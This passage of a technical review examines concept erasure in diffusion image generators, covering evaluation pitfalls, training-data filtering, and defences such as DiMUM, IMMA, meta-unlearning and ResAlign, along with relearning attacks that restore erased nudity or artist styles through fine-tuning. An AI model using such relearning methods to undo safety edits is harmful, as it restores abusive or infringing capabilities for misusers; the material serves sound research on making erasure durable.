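Every percentage in these tests depends on what a detector finds in a picture. NudeNet, a program that looks for exposed body parts, gives each detection a confidence score between 0 and 1, and researchers choose the score at which a detection counts. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) sets this threshold at 0.2 and treats a picture as unsafe if it contains at least one detection from a list of explicit categories. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) sets it at 0.6 and counts body parts instead of pictures. An explicit body part detected with a score of 0.4 would make a picture unsafe in the first paper but would not be counted in the second.

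These choices affect even the unedited model's score. *SafeDiffusion-R1* reports 646 detections of exposed body parts for the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, on the same 4,703 prompts for which Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues reported 796 flagged images. Every flagged image contains at least one detection, so the two papers must have used different settings, detector versions or random starting noise. Readers therefore can't rank two erasure methods by comparing scores from different papers.

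A low threshold catches more real cases but also flags more harmless pictures. Xiang and colleagues found that NudeNet often flagged censored or non-explicit images, so they used a vision-language model to judge nudity instead. People can also check the detector directly, as in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), where five annotators looked for nudity in 2,000 images per method (100 prompts with 20 random starting points each). Their judgments matched the automatic scores on which methods worked best. The never-trained baseline can also reveal detector errors, because any "zebras" detected in its pictures before training are mistakes.

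The number of pictures limits what a score of zero can prove. If a model draws the concept with probability $r$ each time, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent pictures is

$$1-(1-r)^n .$$

At $r=0.03$ and $n=100$, the chance of seeing the concept at least once is about 95%. A tester who finds nothing in 100 pictures can therefore rule out rates much above 3%, but not a rate of 1%. At that rate, a user who generated 300 pictures would very probably see the concept.

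### Why a ruined model passes

A model that produces only grey noise scores very well on every measure of erasure. It never draws the erased concept, searches for prompts and embeddings that would bring the concept back fail, and the model may take a very long time to relearn anything.

Less extreme damage has the same effect. Of the seven methods Lu and colleagues tested, those that best resisted the search for an embedding were generally the worst at generating unrelated concepts, with gradient ascent at one extreme and UCE at the other. Durability scores are therefore not comparable between methods that damage the model to different degrees.

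FID alone is a poor test for this. In Xiang and colleagues' tests on Van Gogh's style, MACE's FID was 12.4, better than the original model's 14.0, but its CLIP score fell from 26.6 to 23.5 on their scale. The model still made realistic pictures, but they matched the prompts less well. Testers need both measures, and they also need to check concepts similar to the erased one, because an average over thousands of general prompts can hide the loss of a few subjects.

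Damage can also inflate the relative cost, since a broken model learns everything slowly. To correct for this, a tester could teach both models a harmless subject that neither has seen, such as a newly designed toy. If $M_{\text{erased}}$ and $M_{\text{never}}$ are the steps they need for the toy, the adjusted cost is

$$R_{\text{adj}}=\frac{N_{\text{erased}}/N_{\text{never}}}{M_{\text{erased}}/M_{\text{never}}} .$$

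In another invented example, the erased model takes 1.2 times as long as the baseline to learn zebras and three times as long to learn the toy, so $R_{\text{adj}}=0.4$. It relearned zebras much faster than its general slowness would predict, which suggests that it had kept some knowledge of them, although the first ratio alone would look like a success. The toy also tests whether users of an open-weight model can still fine-tune it for their own work.

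### Does leaving the material out work better?

If the standard is a model that never saw the concept, a developer could meet it by removing every example of the concept from the training data. This would also largely prevent the concept from returning by accident, because later training on harmless data would have nothing hidden to revive.

In practice, filters miss some of the images they are meant to remove. Like Stable Diffusion 2.0, version 2.1 still generates nudity despite its filtered training data, according to *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025). Child-safety organisations recommend removing pictures of children from datasets that also contain adult sexual content, so Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 automatic ways of finding them. The best found 94%. In a dataset of billions of pictures, the 6% of these pictures that it missed would amount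 to millions.

They then trained generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data, using a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for abusive content. Filtering made the stand-in somewhat harder to generate when people could only prompt the model. They conclude that this kind of filtering gives limited protection to hosted models and none to open-weight ones, whose users can train them further. They acknowledge that the stand-in is much simpler than abusive content, so the exact size of the effect may not carry over.

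Filtering has side effects too. One of the filtered models had trouble drawing playgrounds, presumably because most of its pictures of playgrounds had contained children. The filtered models also made mothers look older. Filtering more broadly is safer but has larger side effects. Creţu and colleagues cite an earlier generator that was trained without any pictures of people. Its developers could not get it to draw a person, a limitation few users would accept.

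Filtering training data may reduce misuse in practice. *Video Deepfake Abuse* finds that across three generations of Stable Diffusion, people used the models less for explicit content when the data had been more heavily filtered. Changes in the models' design or in users' preferences could also explain this.

Filtering is therefore the better choice for a developer who has not yet trained a model and can reliably identify the unwanted pictures. It doesn't help with a removal request that arrives after training, and it doesn't stop someone from training the model on the concept later. A developer can also combine the two approaches, using erasure to remove whatever the filter missed.

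### The least that a claim of irreversibility needs

A developer who claims that an erasure is irreversible should report at least the following:

1. **A baseline.** The never-trained model should match the erased one in size, quality and other training data. Where that costs too much, the developer can add a recently invented concept, erase it, and use the untouched model for comparison.
2. **Further training on all three kinds of picture.** The tests should include unrelated pictures, related pictures and pictures of the concept, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, several learning rates and optimisers, and scores from the first few steps to the point where they level off.
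3. **Relative and absolute cost.** The developer should give $R$ for training on the concept, $G$ for training on other pictures, and the actual number of steps, pictures and hours.
4. **Recovery tests with fixed weights.** These should include at least one search over text and one test that starts from a picture.
5. **Remaining usefulness.** The developer should measure image quality, match to prompts and closely related concepts, and check that the model can still learn something new.
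6. **A checked detector.** The developer should choose the threshold in advance, have people review a sample of the pictures, and report how often the detector is wrong about the baseline.
7. **Repetition.** The results should cover several concepts and several training runs, with harmless stand-ins for anything illegal to generate.

A claim of irreversible erasure should state its limits. A developer could defend the claim that "in five runs of up to 10,000 steps, with the training methods listed, the erased model learned to draw zebras no faster than a model that had never seen one." The broader claim that "this model cannot draw zebras" is false of any open-weight model that someone is willing to train.

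## Can a model be taught a lasting replacement for the concept?

If erased concepts return because erasure leaves the weights at an unstable point, an erasure method could try to move them to a new stable one. Yuan and colleagues designed DiMUM (diffusion model unlearning by memorization) to do this. It trains the model to generate something else in response to the unwanted prompt, using the same loss as the model's original training.

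### Pairing old prompts with new pictures

Suppose a developer wants to replace Van Gogh's style with Abstractionism. The developer takes the prompts that ask for Van Gogh and pairs them with abstract pictures from the retain set. "An image of a dog in Van Gogh style" might now accompany an abstract picture of a dog. If $D'$ is the set of these mismatched pairs, the forget term is the ordinary diffusion loss on them:

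$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x_0,c)\in D',\,t,\,\epsilon}\left[\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\right\|_2^2\right].$$

The retain term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is the same loss on the correctly labelled retain set. The program draws examples from both sets at every update and minimises

$$\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}},$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the replacement. This is the sum in the algorithm that Yuan and colleagues print. One of their equations has the forget term twice and no retain term, which looks like a misprint.

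SalUn can use the same replacement style, but its formula keeps the Van Gogh picture and changes what the model should predict for it. DiMUM always trains the model to predict the noise actually added to the picture.

DiMUM needs no pictures of the unwanted concept, which helps when the pictures are illegal to hold or when nobody can list them all. It also partly answers Kim and colleagues' objection that "violence" has no obvious substitute, because the developer has to find suitable pictures rather than a suitable word. However, the model never trains on pictures that look like a Van Gogh during the erasure, so DiMUM does not directly weaken its ability to paint like him.

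DiMUM's forget term is almost the same as the one in the second version of concept ablation. Kumari and colleagues preferred their first version, but they were judging speed and side effects, not whether the erasure survives further training. Their retain term covered only the anchor concept, whereas DiMUM's covers everything the model should keep. This broader coverage and DiMUM's longer training may explain much of its durability. Yuan and colleagues include concept ablation in their comparison but don't report a separate result for the version with mismatched pairs.

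### When both losses can settle

Erasure with DiMUM has converged when the gradient of the whole sum is zero:

$$\beta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}+\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}=0 .$$

This alone doesn't make the replacement last. The two gradients could be large and merely cancel each other out. If someone then trains the model on the retain set without the mismatched pairs, a small step of size $\eta$ changes the forget loss by about

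$$-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}=\eta\beta\left\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}\right\|^2 .$$

The forget loss rises, so the replacement starts to weaken immediately. It is stable only if both gradients are close to zero separately.

Yuan and colleagues assume this is possible because the pictures in the mismatched pairs come from the retain set. Learning to draw an abstract dog for "Van Gogh" doesn't conflict with learning to draw one for "Abstractionism", as long as the network is large enough to handle both prompts. The assumption is plausible, though they test it only indirectly, through image quality and later training.

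It also applies only to later training on data much like the retain set. Training the model on photographs of a new product minimises a different loss, whose gradient at the new optimum is unlikely to be zero. The weights will move, and the theory doesn't predict whether Van Gogh will return.

### Five classes on a small model

Yuan and colleagues call their test DiMRA, the diffusion model relearning attack. It is ordinary training on pictures that don't include the erased concept, and the person doing the training doesn't need to know what the developer erased. Yuan and colleagues present it as novel, but Suriyakumar and colleagues and *The Illusion of Unlearning* had already reported that such training revives erased concepts.

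The first experiment used a small diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 for a million steps. The researchers erased one class at a time and replaced it with the next class in the dataset's list, so a request for a car produced a bird. Immediately after erasure, a classifier did not detect the erased class in any of 1,000 images, whichever method they used.

They then ran the harmless training that had brought back SalUn's erased classes, once with the original pictures of the other nine classes and once with new ones. The table gives the highest share of generated images that showed the erased class at any point in that training. The first three columns of results are for the original pictures.

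| Erased class | SalUn, 20,000 erasure steps | DiMUM, 10,000 | DiMUM, 20,000 | DiMUM, 20,000, new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 19% | 26% | 3% | 1% |
| Car | 37% | 41% | 3% | 1% |
| Bird | 54% | 57% | 17% | 6% |
| Cat | 81% | 72% | 25% | 20% |
| Deer | 66% | 63% | 22% | 12% |

DiMUM is clearly better than SalUn after the same number of erasure steps. But DiMUM after 10,000 steps performs about as well as SalUn after 20,000, so part of its advantage is that it needs fewer steps. SalUn might continue to improve with more steps. Yuan and colleagues ran DiMUM for 40,000 steps on the three animals, and the highest rate of return fell below 6% for each. There is no 40,000-step result for SalUn.

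A third method, Sfront, raises the loss on the unwanted pictures. After 2,000 erasure steps, the erased classes still came back in at least 96% of images when later training used the original pictures. Erasing cars with Sfront made the model's pictures unrecognisable at about 2,050 steps, so the erasure could not run for much longer.

DiMUM's durability on CIFAR-10 didn't come from damaging the model. After 20,000 steps, its FID ranged from 14.7 to 17.5 across classes, compared with 16.0 to 21.5 for SalUn.

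The experiment can't show what happens to knowledge that a user could reach in another way. Each class in this model has a single label, so replacing the picture attached to "car" removes the only direct way to request a car. With a text-to-image model, a user can request the same subject in many ways.

### Van Gogh becomes Abstractionism

The second experiment is closer to real use. It started from a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had fine-tuned for 20,000 steps on UnlearnCanvas, a dataset made for testing erasure. The dataset covers 20 kinds of object in 50 styles, with 20 pictures for each combination. Yuan and colleagues used its 400 Van Gogh pictures as the forget set and the other 19,600 as the retain set.

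They erased Van Gogh's style with six methods, then trained each model for 10,000 steps on synthetic pictures in the remaining styles. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* uses the same dataset and lists Monet, Impressionism and Expressionism among its styles, so the harmless training included styles close to Van Gogh's. That makes the test more demanding than training on unrelated pictures would.

The table gives the highest share of images that showed Van Gogh's style during the later training, and the FID immediately after erasure.

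| Method | Return after 1,000 erasure steps | 2,000 | 5,000 | FID after 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept ablation | 100% | 100% | 99% | 52.4 | 56.8 | 70.5 |
| ESD | 100% | 98% | 91% | 69.3 | 67.4 | 70.8 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | 100% | 98% | 71.3 | 62.7 | 54.5 |
| SHS | 60% | 35% | 12% | 49.0 | 45.7 | 44.2 |
| SalUn | 78% | 39% | 9% | 43.1 | 41.1 | 41.0 |
| DiMUM | 17% | 2% | 1% | 42.7 | 40.9 | 48.1 |

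For concept ablation, ESD and EraseDiff, about 400 steps of harmless training were enough to reverse the erasure.

The scoring was lenient. An image counted as a Van Gogh if his style was among the classifier's three best guesses, and three random guesses out of 50 styles would include his 6% of the time. DiMUM's 2% is therefore as good a result as this test can reasonably give, and the difference between 2% and 1% means very little.

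Yuan and colleagues generated the pictures for the later training by prompting the original model with the retain set's captions. They treat these pictures as a stand-in for ones a user could generate with the erased model, which assumes that the erasure left its other abilities intact. That assumption is reasonable for DiMUM and SalUn, whose FIDs are fairly low, but less so for ESD. Training on the original model's pictures may also pull the weights back towards the original more strongly than training on a user's own photographs would.

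### Does the replacement stay?

If DiMUM works as intended, the model should continue to produce Abstractionism when someone asks for Van Gogh, even after harmless training. Yuan and colleagues checked 100 images at intervals during that training. The lowest shares in the replacement style were:

| Method | 1,000 erasure steps | 2,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EraseDiff | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SHS | 2% | 14% | 35% |
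| SalUn | 9% | 9% | 40% |
| DiMUM | 39% | 59% | 91% |

Concept ablation and ESD are missing because their replacements don't correspond to a style that the classifier knows.

After 5,000 steps of DiMUM, the replacement held very well. After 2,000, it held much less well, even though Van Gogh's style rarely returned. At the worst point, 41% of the images were no longer in the replacement style, but Van Gogh's style never appeared in more than 2%, so at least 39% were in neither style.

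That is good news for someone who only wants Van Gogh gone. But the response to the prompt changed a great deal, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that erasure lasts because the weights stay where DiMUM left them. The comparison with SalUn also suggests that a persistent replacement matters less than it first appears. SalUn after 5,000 steps and DiMUM after 1,000 kept the replacement about equally often (40% and 39%), but Van Gogh returned in 9% of SalUn's images and 17% of DiMUM's.

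### How long should a developer keep erasing?

More erasure steps made DiMUM more durable in both experiments, but they eventually made the large model's other pictures worse. Between 2,000 and 5,000 steps, the return rate fell by one percentage point while the FID rose from 40.9 to 48.1. SalUn's FID stayed almost level and ended at 41.0.

Yuan and colleagues argue that 5,000 steps are too few for such a large model to converge on both losses, so its quality dips on the way to a new optimum. If they are right, the FID should fall again with further training, as it did for EraseDiff and SHS. But DiMUM's FID was better at 1,000 and 2,000 steps than at 5,000, and there are no results beyond 5,000 to show a recovery. The replacement may instead interfere with the rest of the model when $\beta$ is large or training goes on too long. Testing several values of $\beta$ would help distinguish these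 explanations.

On these results, a developer should stop at about 2,000 steps, where DiMUM had the best FID of the six methods and a return rate of 2%. A developer erasing another concept could not know the best stopping point in advance, and would have to save the model at several points, put each copy through harmless training and compare them. If that training were as long as in this experiment, each copy would need 10,000 steps, five times as many as the erasure.

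Yuan and colleagues note that unlearning loses its purpose if it takes nearly as long as retraining, and they consider 1,000 or 2,000 steps reasonable against the 20,000 that produced their starting model. Those 20,000 steps cover only the fine-tuning on UnlearnCanvas. Stable Diffusion had already learned Van Gogh's name from the web, so repeating the fine-tuning without his pictures would not produce a model that had never learned about him. Compared with training Stable Diffusion from scratch, even 5,000 steps is very little.

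The retain set is a larger problem for a commercial model. In this experiment it contained every picture from the fine-tuning data except the Van Goghs. Nobody could run DiMUM in the same way on the billions of pictures behind Stable Diffusion, so a developer would have to choose a sample. The weights would then fit that sample, and subjects missing from it could deteriorate. The published FIDs wouldn't measure that deterioration, because they compare the model's pictures only with the UnlearnCanvas retain set.

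### What other prompts can still reach

A model taught a new meaning for a prompt may still be able to produce the old images. After Kumari and colleagues used their method to overwrite Van Gogh's name with generic painting, the model could still produce *The Starry Night* from the prompt "starry night painting". They could fix this by overwriting the title too, but only after noticing the problem.

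They met the same difficulty with memorised images. They asked ChatGPT to reword each image's caption so that the model would produce similar content, and many of the rewordings still retrieved the memorised picture. They therefore added the three worst rewordings to the list of prompts to overwrite. Across eight such images, the share of near-copies produced by the original caption fell from 60% to 0.3%. This is impressive for the prompts on the list, but a privacy request concerns the photograph itself, whichever caption retrieves it.

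DiMUM has the same potential weakness, and the published experiments don't test for it. Yuan and colleagues used the same prompt template, "An image of a dog in Van Gogh style" with only the object changed, to erase the style and to check whether it had returned. They didn't try prompts that asked for *The Starry Night* or described thick, swirling brushwork without naming the artist. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been trained on images of both before it was fine-tuned on UnlearnCanvas, and nothing in DiMUM's retain set would train the model to respond to those prompts differently.

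Varying the prompts during erasure should help. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) applies this idea to ESD and UCE and reports strong improvements in erasing the video game character Mario from most kinds of prompt. The improvement was noticeably smaller for prompts that described him without naming him. A developer could give DiMUM the same wider range of prompts, since its mismatched pairs can contain any text. The list would still be finite, and each addition risks affecting similar concepts that the model should keep, because a vague description of Mario also fits other men with moustaches and overalls.

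How far a replacement spreads also depends on which weights a method trains. When Kumari and colleagues changed only the text embedding, a small spelling mistake in the name was enough to bring the concept back. Training the cross-attention layers made the replacement much more resistant to misspellings. DiMUM freezes the text encoder and trains the denoising network, so its replacements may also resist misspellings, but this is little evidence that they would hold for prompts that use paintings' titles or descriptions.

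A simple test could show whether DiMUM destroys a model's ability to paint like Van Gogh or only reassigns his name. The original model would start an image in Van Gogh's style and the DiMUM model would finish it, as Lu and colleagues did with other methods. DiMUM never trains on pictures in his style, so it may well do poorly on this test, even though it does well on DiMRA.

### How far has DiMUM earned the word "irreversible"?

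Yuan and colleagues are fairly careful with the word "irreversible". Their title says "towards", and they describe the CIFAR-10 result after 40,000 steps as showing DiMUM's potential for irreversible unlearning. They have shown that DiMUM resists continued training on data like the retain set, and that it does so better than five earlier methods on one style. This matters to honest users, who may restore a concept by accident, because accidental restorations are harder to police than deliberate ones.

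A result from one style is weak evidence for a general claim. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* tested ten UnlearnCanvas styles, with 5,000 images for each, and found that results depend on the style. With ESD, for example, crayon drawings were the hardest to remove, at 85% success. DiMUM's return rate on CIFAR-10 also varied, from 3% for airplanes to 25% for cats. Results could differ again for faces, characters and nudity, which are the concepts people most want to erase.

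The experiments also leave out training on the erased concept itself, which *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4. After six methods had erased Van Gogh's style, the researchers used LoRA to train each model on imitations generated by the original model. They measured an erasure rate, which falls as a detector finds the style more often. With CeFlune, a recent method, the rate fell from 99% to 6.5% within 50 steps and to zero within 100. ESD, UCE and two other methods ended between 1.5% and 18.5%. Only AdvUnlearn, which trains against prompts designed to bring a concept back, kept most of its erasure, with its rate falling from 92% to 72.5%. The training used one picture per step, so 100 pictures or fewer restored the style in most of these models.

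DiMUM was not among the six. It might slow this kind of training, because the model would first have to unlearn a replacement it had learned thoroughly. The effect might be very small, though, if the network still encodes the brushwork and only has to relink it to the name. A test would also need a baseline model that was never trained on the style, to distinguish either outcome from new learning.

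The choice of optimiser or learning rate could also affect whether the replacement lasts. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes a defence based on plain gradient descent. When the researchers retrained Stable Diffusion with Adam, a widely used optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, the defence was about as easy to reverse as existing methods. For language models, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of the well-known unlearning methods it tested could prevent deliberate relearning once the researchers had tried enough learning rates. Yuan and colleagues report results for different pictures and lengths of erasure, but not for different optimisers or learning rates.

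No independent group appears to have replicated DiMUM. Yuan and colleagues don't compare it with meta-unlearning, an earlier defence that Gao and colleagues built to stop models from relearning. The most useful next experiment would give models treated with each method the same further training, on harmless pictures and on the concept itself, and then prompt each model for *The Starry Night* by title.

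## Can a model be trained in advance to resist fine-tuning?

A developer can simulate other people's fine-tuning before releasing a model. While erasing a concept, the developer fine-tunes a temporary copy, checks how much of the concept comes back, and adjusts the original weights so that less would come back next time. After many rounds, the weights should be a poor starting point for relearning the concept.

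The technique borrows from meta-learning, which normally looks for starting weights that let a model learn new tasks quickly. These defences instead look for weights that make the model slow to learn one particular thing.

### IMMA, an early attempt

Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, called this "immunizing" a model. They set it up as two nested problems:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathcal{L}(\theta,\phi^{*})\qquad\text{where}\qquad \phi^{*}=\arg\min_{\phi}\mathcal{L}(\theta,\phi).$$

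Here $\theta$ stands for the weights that the developer releases, $\phi$ for the weights that a fine-tuner trains, and $\mathcal{L}$ for the fine-tuning loss on pictures of the unwanted concept. The inner problem simulates the fine-tuner minimizing this loss. The outer problem is to find released weights that keep the loss high even after fine-tuning. Solving the inner problem fully in every round would take too long, so IMMA takes a single gradient step. In the outer problem, IMMA changes only the cross-attention layers.

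Zheng and Yeh used ESD to erase ten objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one object per model, and then tried to restore each object by fine-tuning the model with LoRA on 20 pictures. On average, a classifier's recognition rate for the erased object rose from 1.3% to 45.5% without IMMA, but reached only 2.2% with it.

Protecting one concept made the model worse at generating others. After IMMA altered the model, but before anyone fine-tuned it, recognition of the other nine objects fell from 70.6% to 49.3%. When the protected concept was a garbage truck, recognition of the others fell from 63.8% to 25.5%. Zheng and Yeh acknowledge this damage as a limitation, along with their focus on one concept at a time.

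IMMA was also less reliable when Zheng and Yeh used DreamBooth to teach the model new objects. For two of ten objects, a chair and a lighthouse, the immunised model's pictures resembled the real object more closely than the unprotected model's. A later paper, *GIFT* (2025), aims to immunise diffusion models while retaining safe concepts.

### Meta-unlearning, line by line

Meta-unlearning, from Gao and colleagues, adds a rehearsal to an existing erasure method. It works as follows:

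1. The developer chooses the starting weights. For ESD and SDD these are the original model's weights, because the erasure happens during the procedure. For UCE and RECE, the developer solves for the edited weights first and starts from those.
2. The program draws a batch of unwanted pictures, $D_{\text{FT}}$, from the forget set.
3. For ESD and SDD, it computes the gradient of the usual erasure loss and multiplies it by a scale factor $\gamma_1$.
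4. In the inner loop, it copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy on the unwanted pictures for $M$ steps, using the ordinary diffusion loss. Each step is $\theta^{\text{FT}}\leftarrow\theta^{\text{FT}}-\tau\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^{\text{FT}};D_{\text{FT}})$, where $\tau$ is the learning rate.
5. It scores the fine-tuned copy with a "meta objective", works out how that score depends on the weights before the copy was fine-tuned, and multiplies this second gradient by $\gamma_2$.
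6. It adds the two gradients, takes one step on the real weights, discards the copy and returns to step 2.

The meta objective, which the program tries to make as small as possible, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{meta}}=-\mathcal{L}(\theta^{\text{FT}};D_{\text{FT}})-\zeta\left[\mathcal{L}(\theta^{\text{FT}};D_{\text{retain}})-\mathcal{L}(\theta;D_{\text{retain}})\right].$$

The first term rewards weights that still denoise the unwanted pictures badly after simulated fine-tuning. The bracket measures how much that fine-tuning harms the model's ordinary pictures. The minus sign in front of it means the developer deliberately increases this harm, and $\zeta$ controls by how much. Gao and colleagues call this self-destruction. They hope that fine-tuning the model to restore nudity will make it lose related harmless concepts, such as skin, which would otherwise make relearning easier.

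### What the objective does to the gradients

A first-order expansion shows how this works. Write $g$ for the gradient of the diffusion loss on the unwanted pictures and $r$ for its gradient on the retain set. After one inner step, $\theta^{\text{FT}}=\theta-\tau g$. To first order, the loss on the unwanted pictures has then fallen by $\tau\|g\|^2$, and the loss on the retain set has changed by $-\tau\,g\cdot r$. Substituting both into the meta objective gives

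$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{meta}}\approx-\mathcal{L}(\theta;D_{\text{FT}})+\tau\|g\|^2+\tau\zeta\,g\cdot r .$$

Minimising $-\mathcal{L}(\theta;D_{\text{FT}})$ is gradient ascent on the forget set. Minimising $\tau\|g\|^2$ flattens the loss around the released weights, so each fine-tuning step towards the concept makes less progress. Minimising $g\cdot r$ pushes the two gradients more than 90 degrees apart, so a step that improves the unwanted pictures makes the ordinary ones worse.

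Suppose $\|g\|=2$ and $g\cdot r=-1$. A fine-tuning step of size 0.1 lowers the loss on the unwanted pictures by 0.4 and raises the loss on the retain set by 0.1. If meta-unlearning halved $g$ without changing its direction, the same step would lower the loss on the unwanted pictures by only 0.1 and raise the loss on the retain set by 0.05.

The dot product is symmetric, so when it is negative, training on the retain set also makes the unwanted pictures harder to draw. That may be why meta-unlearning makes the unwanted concept less likely to return by accident, even though its inner loop simulates only training on that concept.

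The expansion shows a drawback of the self-destruction term. At a minimum of the retain loss, $r$ is zero and the term vanishes. To first order, then, self-destruction works only if the developer leaves the model short of its best performance on ordinary pictures. DiMUM instead aims for a point where the model has converged on everything it should keep.

Gao and colleagues tracked $g\cdot r$ over 100 steps of meta-unlearning on a UCE model, only in the first cross-attention layer. The values were noisy but trended downward. This partly supports the mechanism, but self-destruction requires the product to be negative, and a falling value can still be positive.

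### Results on Stable Diffusion

In their main test, Gao and colleagues erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six methods, with and without the meta objective. They then fine-tuned each model for up to 300 steps on pictures generated by FLUX.1. The nude pictures came from five prompts, and the harmless ones showed dogs, cats, desks, houses and trees. The table gives the share of test images with nudity, first without and then with meta-unlearning. The share for the original model was 97%. ESD-u-1 and ESD-u-3 are weak and strong versions of ESD-u, and ESD-f-3 trains the whole U-Net.

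| Method | Before further training | 50 steps, nude pictures | 300 steps, nude pictures | 300 steps, harmless pictures | FID before further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u-1 | 6% / 0% | 19% / 8% | 35% / 26% | 15% / 4% | 16.0 / 17.0 |
| ESD-u-3 | 4% / 0% | 27% / 4% | 34% / 27% | 6% / 3% | 20.5 / 20.0 |
| ESD-f-3 | 6% / 0% | 32% / 2% | 56% / 33% | 15% / 6% | 21.4 / 18.5 |
| SDD | 1% / 0% | 33% / 20% | 54% / 49% | 18% / 8% | 21.1 / 21.8 |
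| UCE | 17% / 1% | 37% / 25% | 37% / 25% | 27% / 4% | 17.6 / 19.2 |
| RECE | 5% / 4% | 16% / 7% | 23% / 13% | 8% / 6% | 17.5 / 18.2 |

Meta-unlearning lowered every nudity score, with little change in image quality (the original model's FID was 16.7). It delayed deliberate relearning but didn't prevent it. With ESD-f-3, nudity appeared in 2% of images after 50 fine-tuning steps, 26% after 100 and 38% after 200. The longest test was too short to show where the scores level off. On a second set of nude pictures, made from a single prompt, the score for UCE with meta-unlearning rose from 21% at 200 steps to 43% at 300.

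The choice of erasure method mattered as much as meta-unlearning. After 300 steps of fine-tuning on the nude pictures in the table, RECE without meta-unlearning scored lower than any of the other five methods did with it.

The results for harmless training are better, but partly because meta-unlearning also made the initial erasure stronger. Without meta-unlearning, UCE's score started at 17% and rose by about 10 percentage points after harmless training. With it, the score started at 1% and rose by about 3 points. Meta-unlearning therefore does protect against harmless training, but by less than the final scores suggest.

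For SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, Gao and colleagues provide sample pictures but no detection rates or FIDs. They erased nudity, SpongeBob, Snoopy and the styles of two living or recent artists, then fine-tuned on each concept for 100 steps. In the samples, the ordinary erased models relearned the concept and the meta-unlearned ones did not. The scores for Stable Diffusion 1.4 rose quickly after 50 steps, so 100 steps is too short a test to show lasting resistance.

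Gao and colleagues found that rehearsing more fine-tuning steps gave ESD-u-3 weaker protection, even though real fine-tuning takes many steps. As the number of inner steps rose from one to three to five, nudity after deliberate training rose from 27% to 28% to 32%, while the FID before training improved from 20.5 to 17.9. These figures need checking, because the FID reported for one inner step matches the plain ESD-u-3 model in the main results, not the meta-unlearned one. If the figures are right, the defence doesn't work simply by imitating a fine-tuner accurately.

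### ResAlign and the Moreau envelope

ResAlign, which Li and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, rehearses a wider range of fine-tuning and does not reward self-destruction. Its objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta)+\alpha\mathcal{R}(\theta)+\beta\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\text{FT}})-\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\right].$$

The harm loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}$ is the negative of the diffusion loss on unsafe pictures, so minimising it amounts to gradient ascent on the diffusion loss. The term $\mathcal{R}$ keeps the model's predictions for ordinary prompts close to the original's. The bracketed term compares the harm loss after simulated fine-tuning with its value before, which penalises the model for regaining unsafe abilities.

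To minimise the bracket, the program needs to know how a small change in the released weights $\theta$ would alter the fine-tuned weights $\theta_{\text{FT}}$. An exact calculation has to follow every fine-tuning step and store every intermediate model, which takes too much memory. Li and colleagues replace that sequence of steps with a single optimisation problem, using the Moreau envelope. For a fine-tuning loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{FT}}$, the envelope at $\theta$ is

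$$\min_{\theta'}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{FT}}(\theta')+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\|\theta'-\theta\|^2\right].$$

The minimum balances a low loss on the new pictures against the distance from the starting weights, and a small $\gamma$ penalizes distance more heavily. ResAlign treats the weights at this minimum as the result of fine-tuning. This approximation is reasonable when someone briefly trains a good model, but poorer when they train it for a long time.

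At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $\theta'$ is zero, so

$$\theta_{\text{FT}}=\theta-\gamma\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{FT}}(\theta_{\text{FT}}).$$

This looks like one large gradient step, except that the gradient comes from the end point. Differentiating the equation gives the quantity the program needs:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\text{FT}})=(I+\gamma H)^{-1}h .$$

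Here $h$ is the gradient of the harm loss at the fine-tuned weights, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss at the same weights. Both depend only on these final weights, so the program can discard the intermediate models. It also avoids a matrix inversion, which would be far too large to compute, by starting at $x=0$ and repeating $x\leftarrow h-\gamma Hx$ five times.

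With a single weight, $h=1$ and $\gamma H=0.5$, the exact answer is 0.667, and the five rounds give 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.688. With $\gamma H=2$, the exact answer is 0.333, but the rounds give 1, −1, 3, −5 and 11, moving further away each time. Li and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1 and report that the calculation converges quickly in practice, though larger values of $\gamma$ make it less stable.

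For each update of the real weights, ResAlign simulates several fine-tuning runs on different pictures. It draws each run's learning rate from $10^{-4}$, $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-6}$, and its number of steps from 5, 10, 20 and 30. It also varies the optimiser, the loss, and whether the run uses LoRA or full fine-tuning.

This variety appears to matter more than the Moreau envelope. In a test that added the components one by one, 22.7% of images were unsafe after harmless fine-tuning when none of the components were used. Adding the envelope calculation reduced this to 18.3%, then varying the rehearsal pictures reduced it to 3.2%, and finally varying the settings reduced it to 1.9%. The envelope did little by itself, though it might have contributed more if it had been added last.

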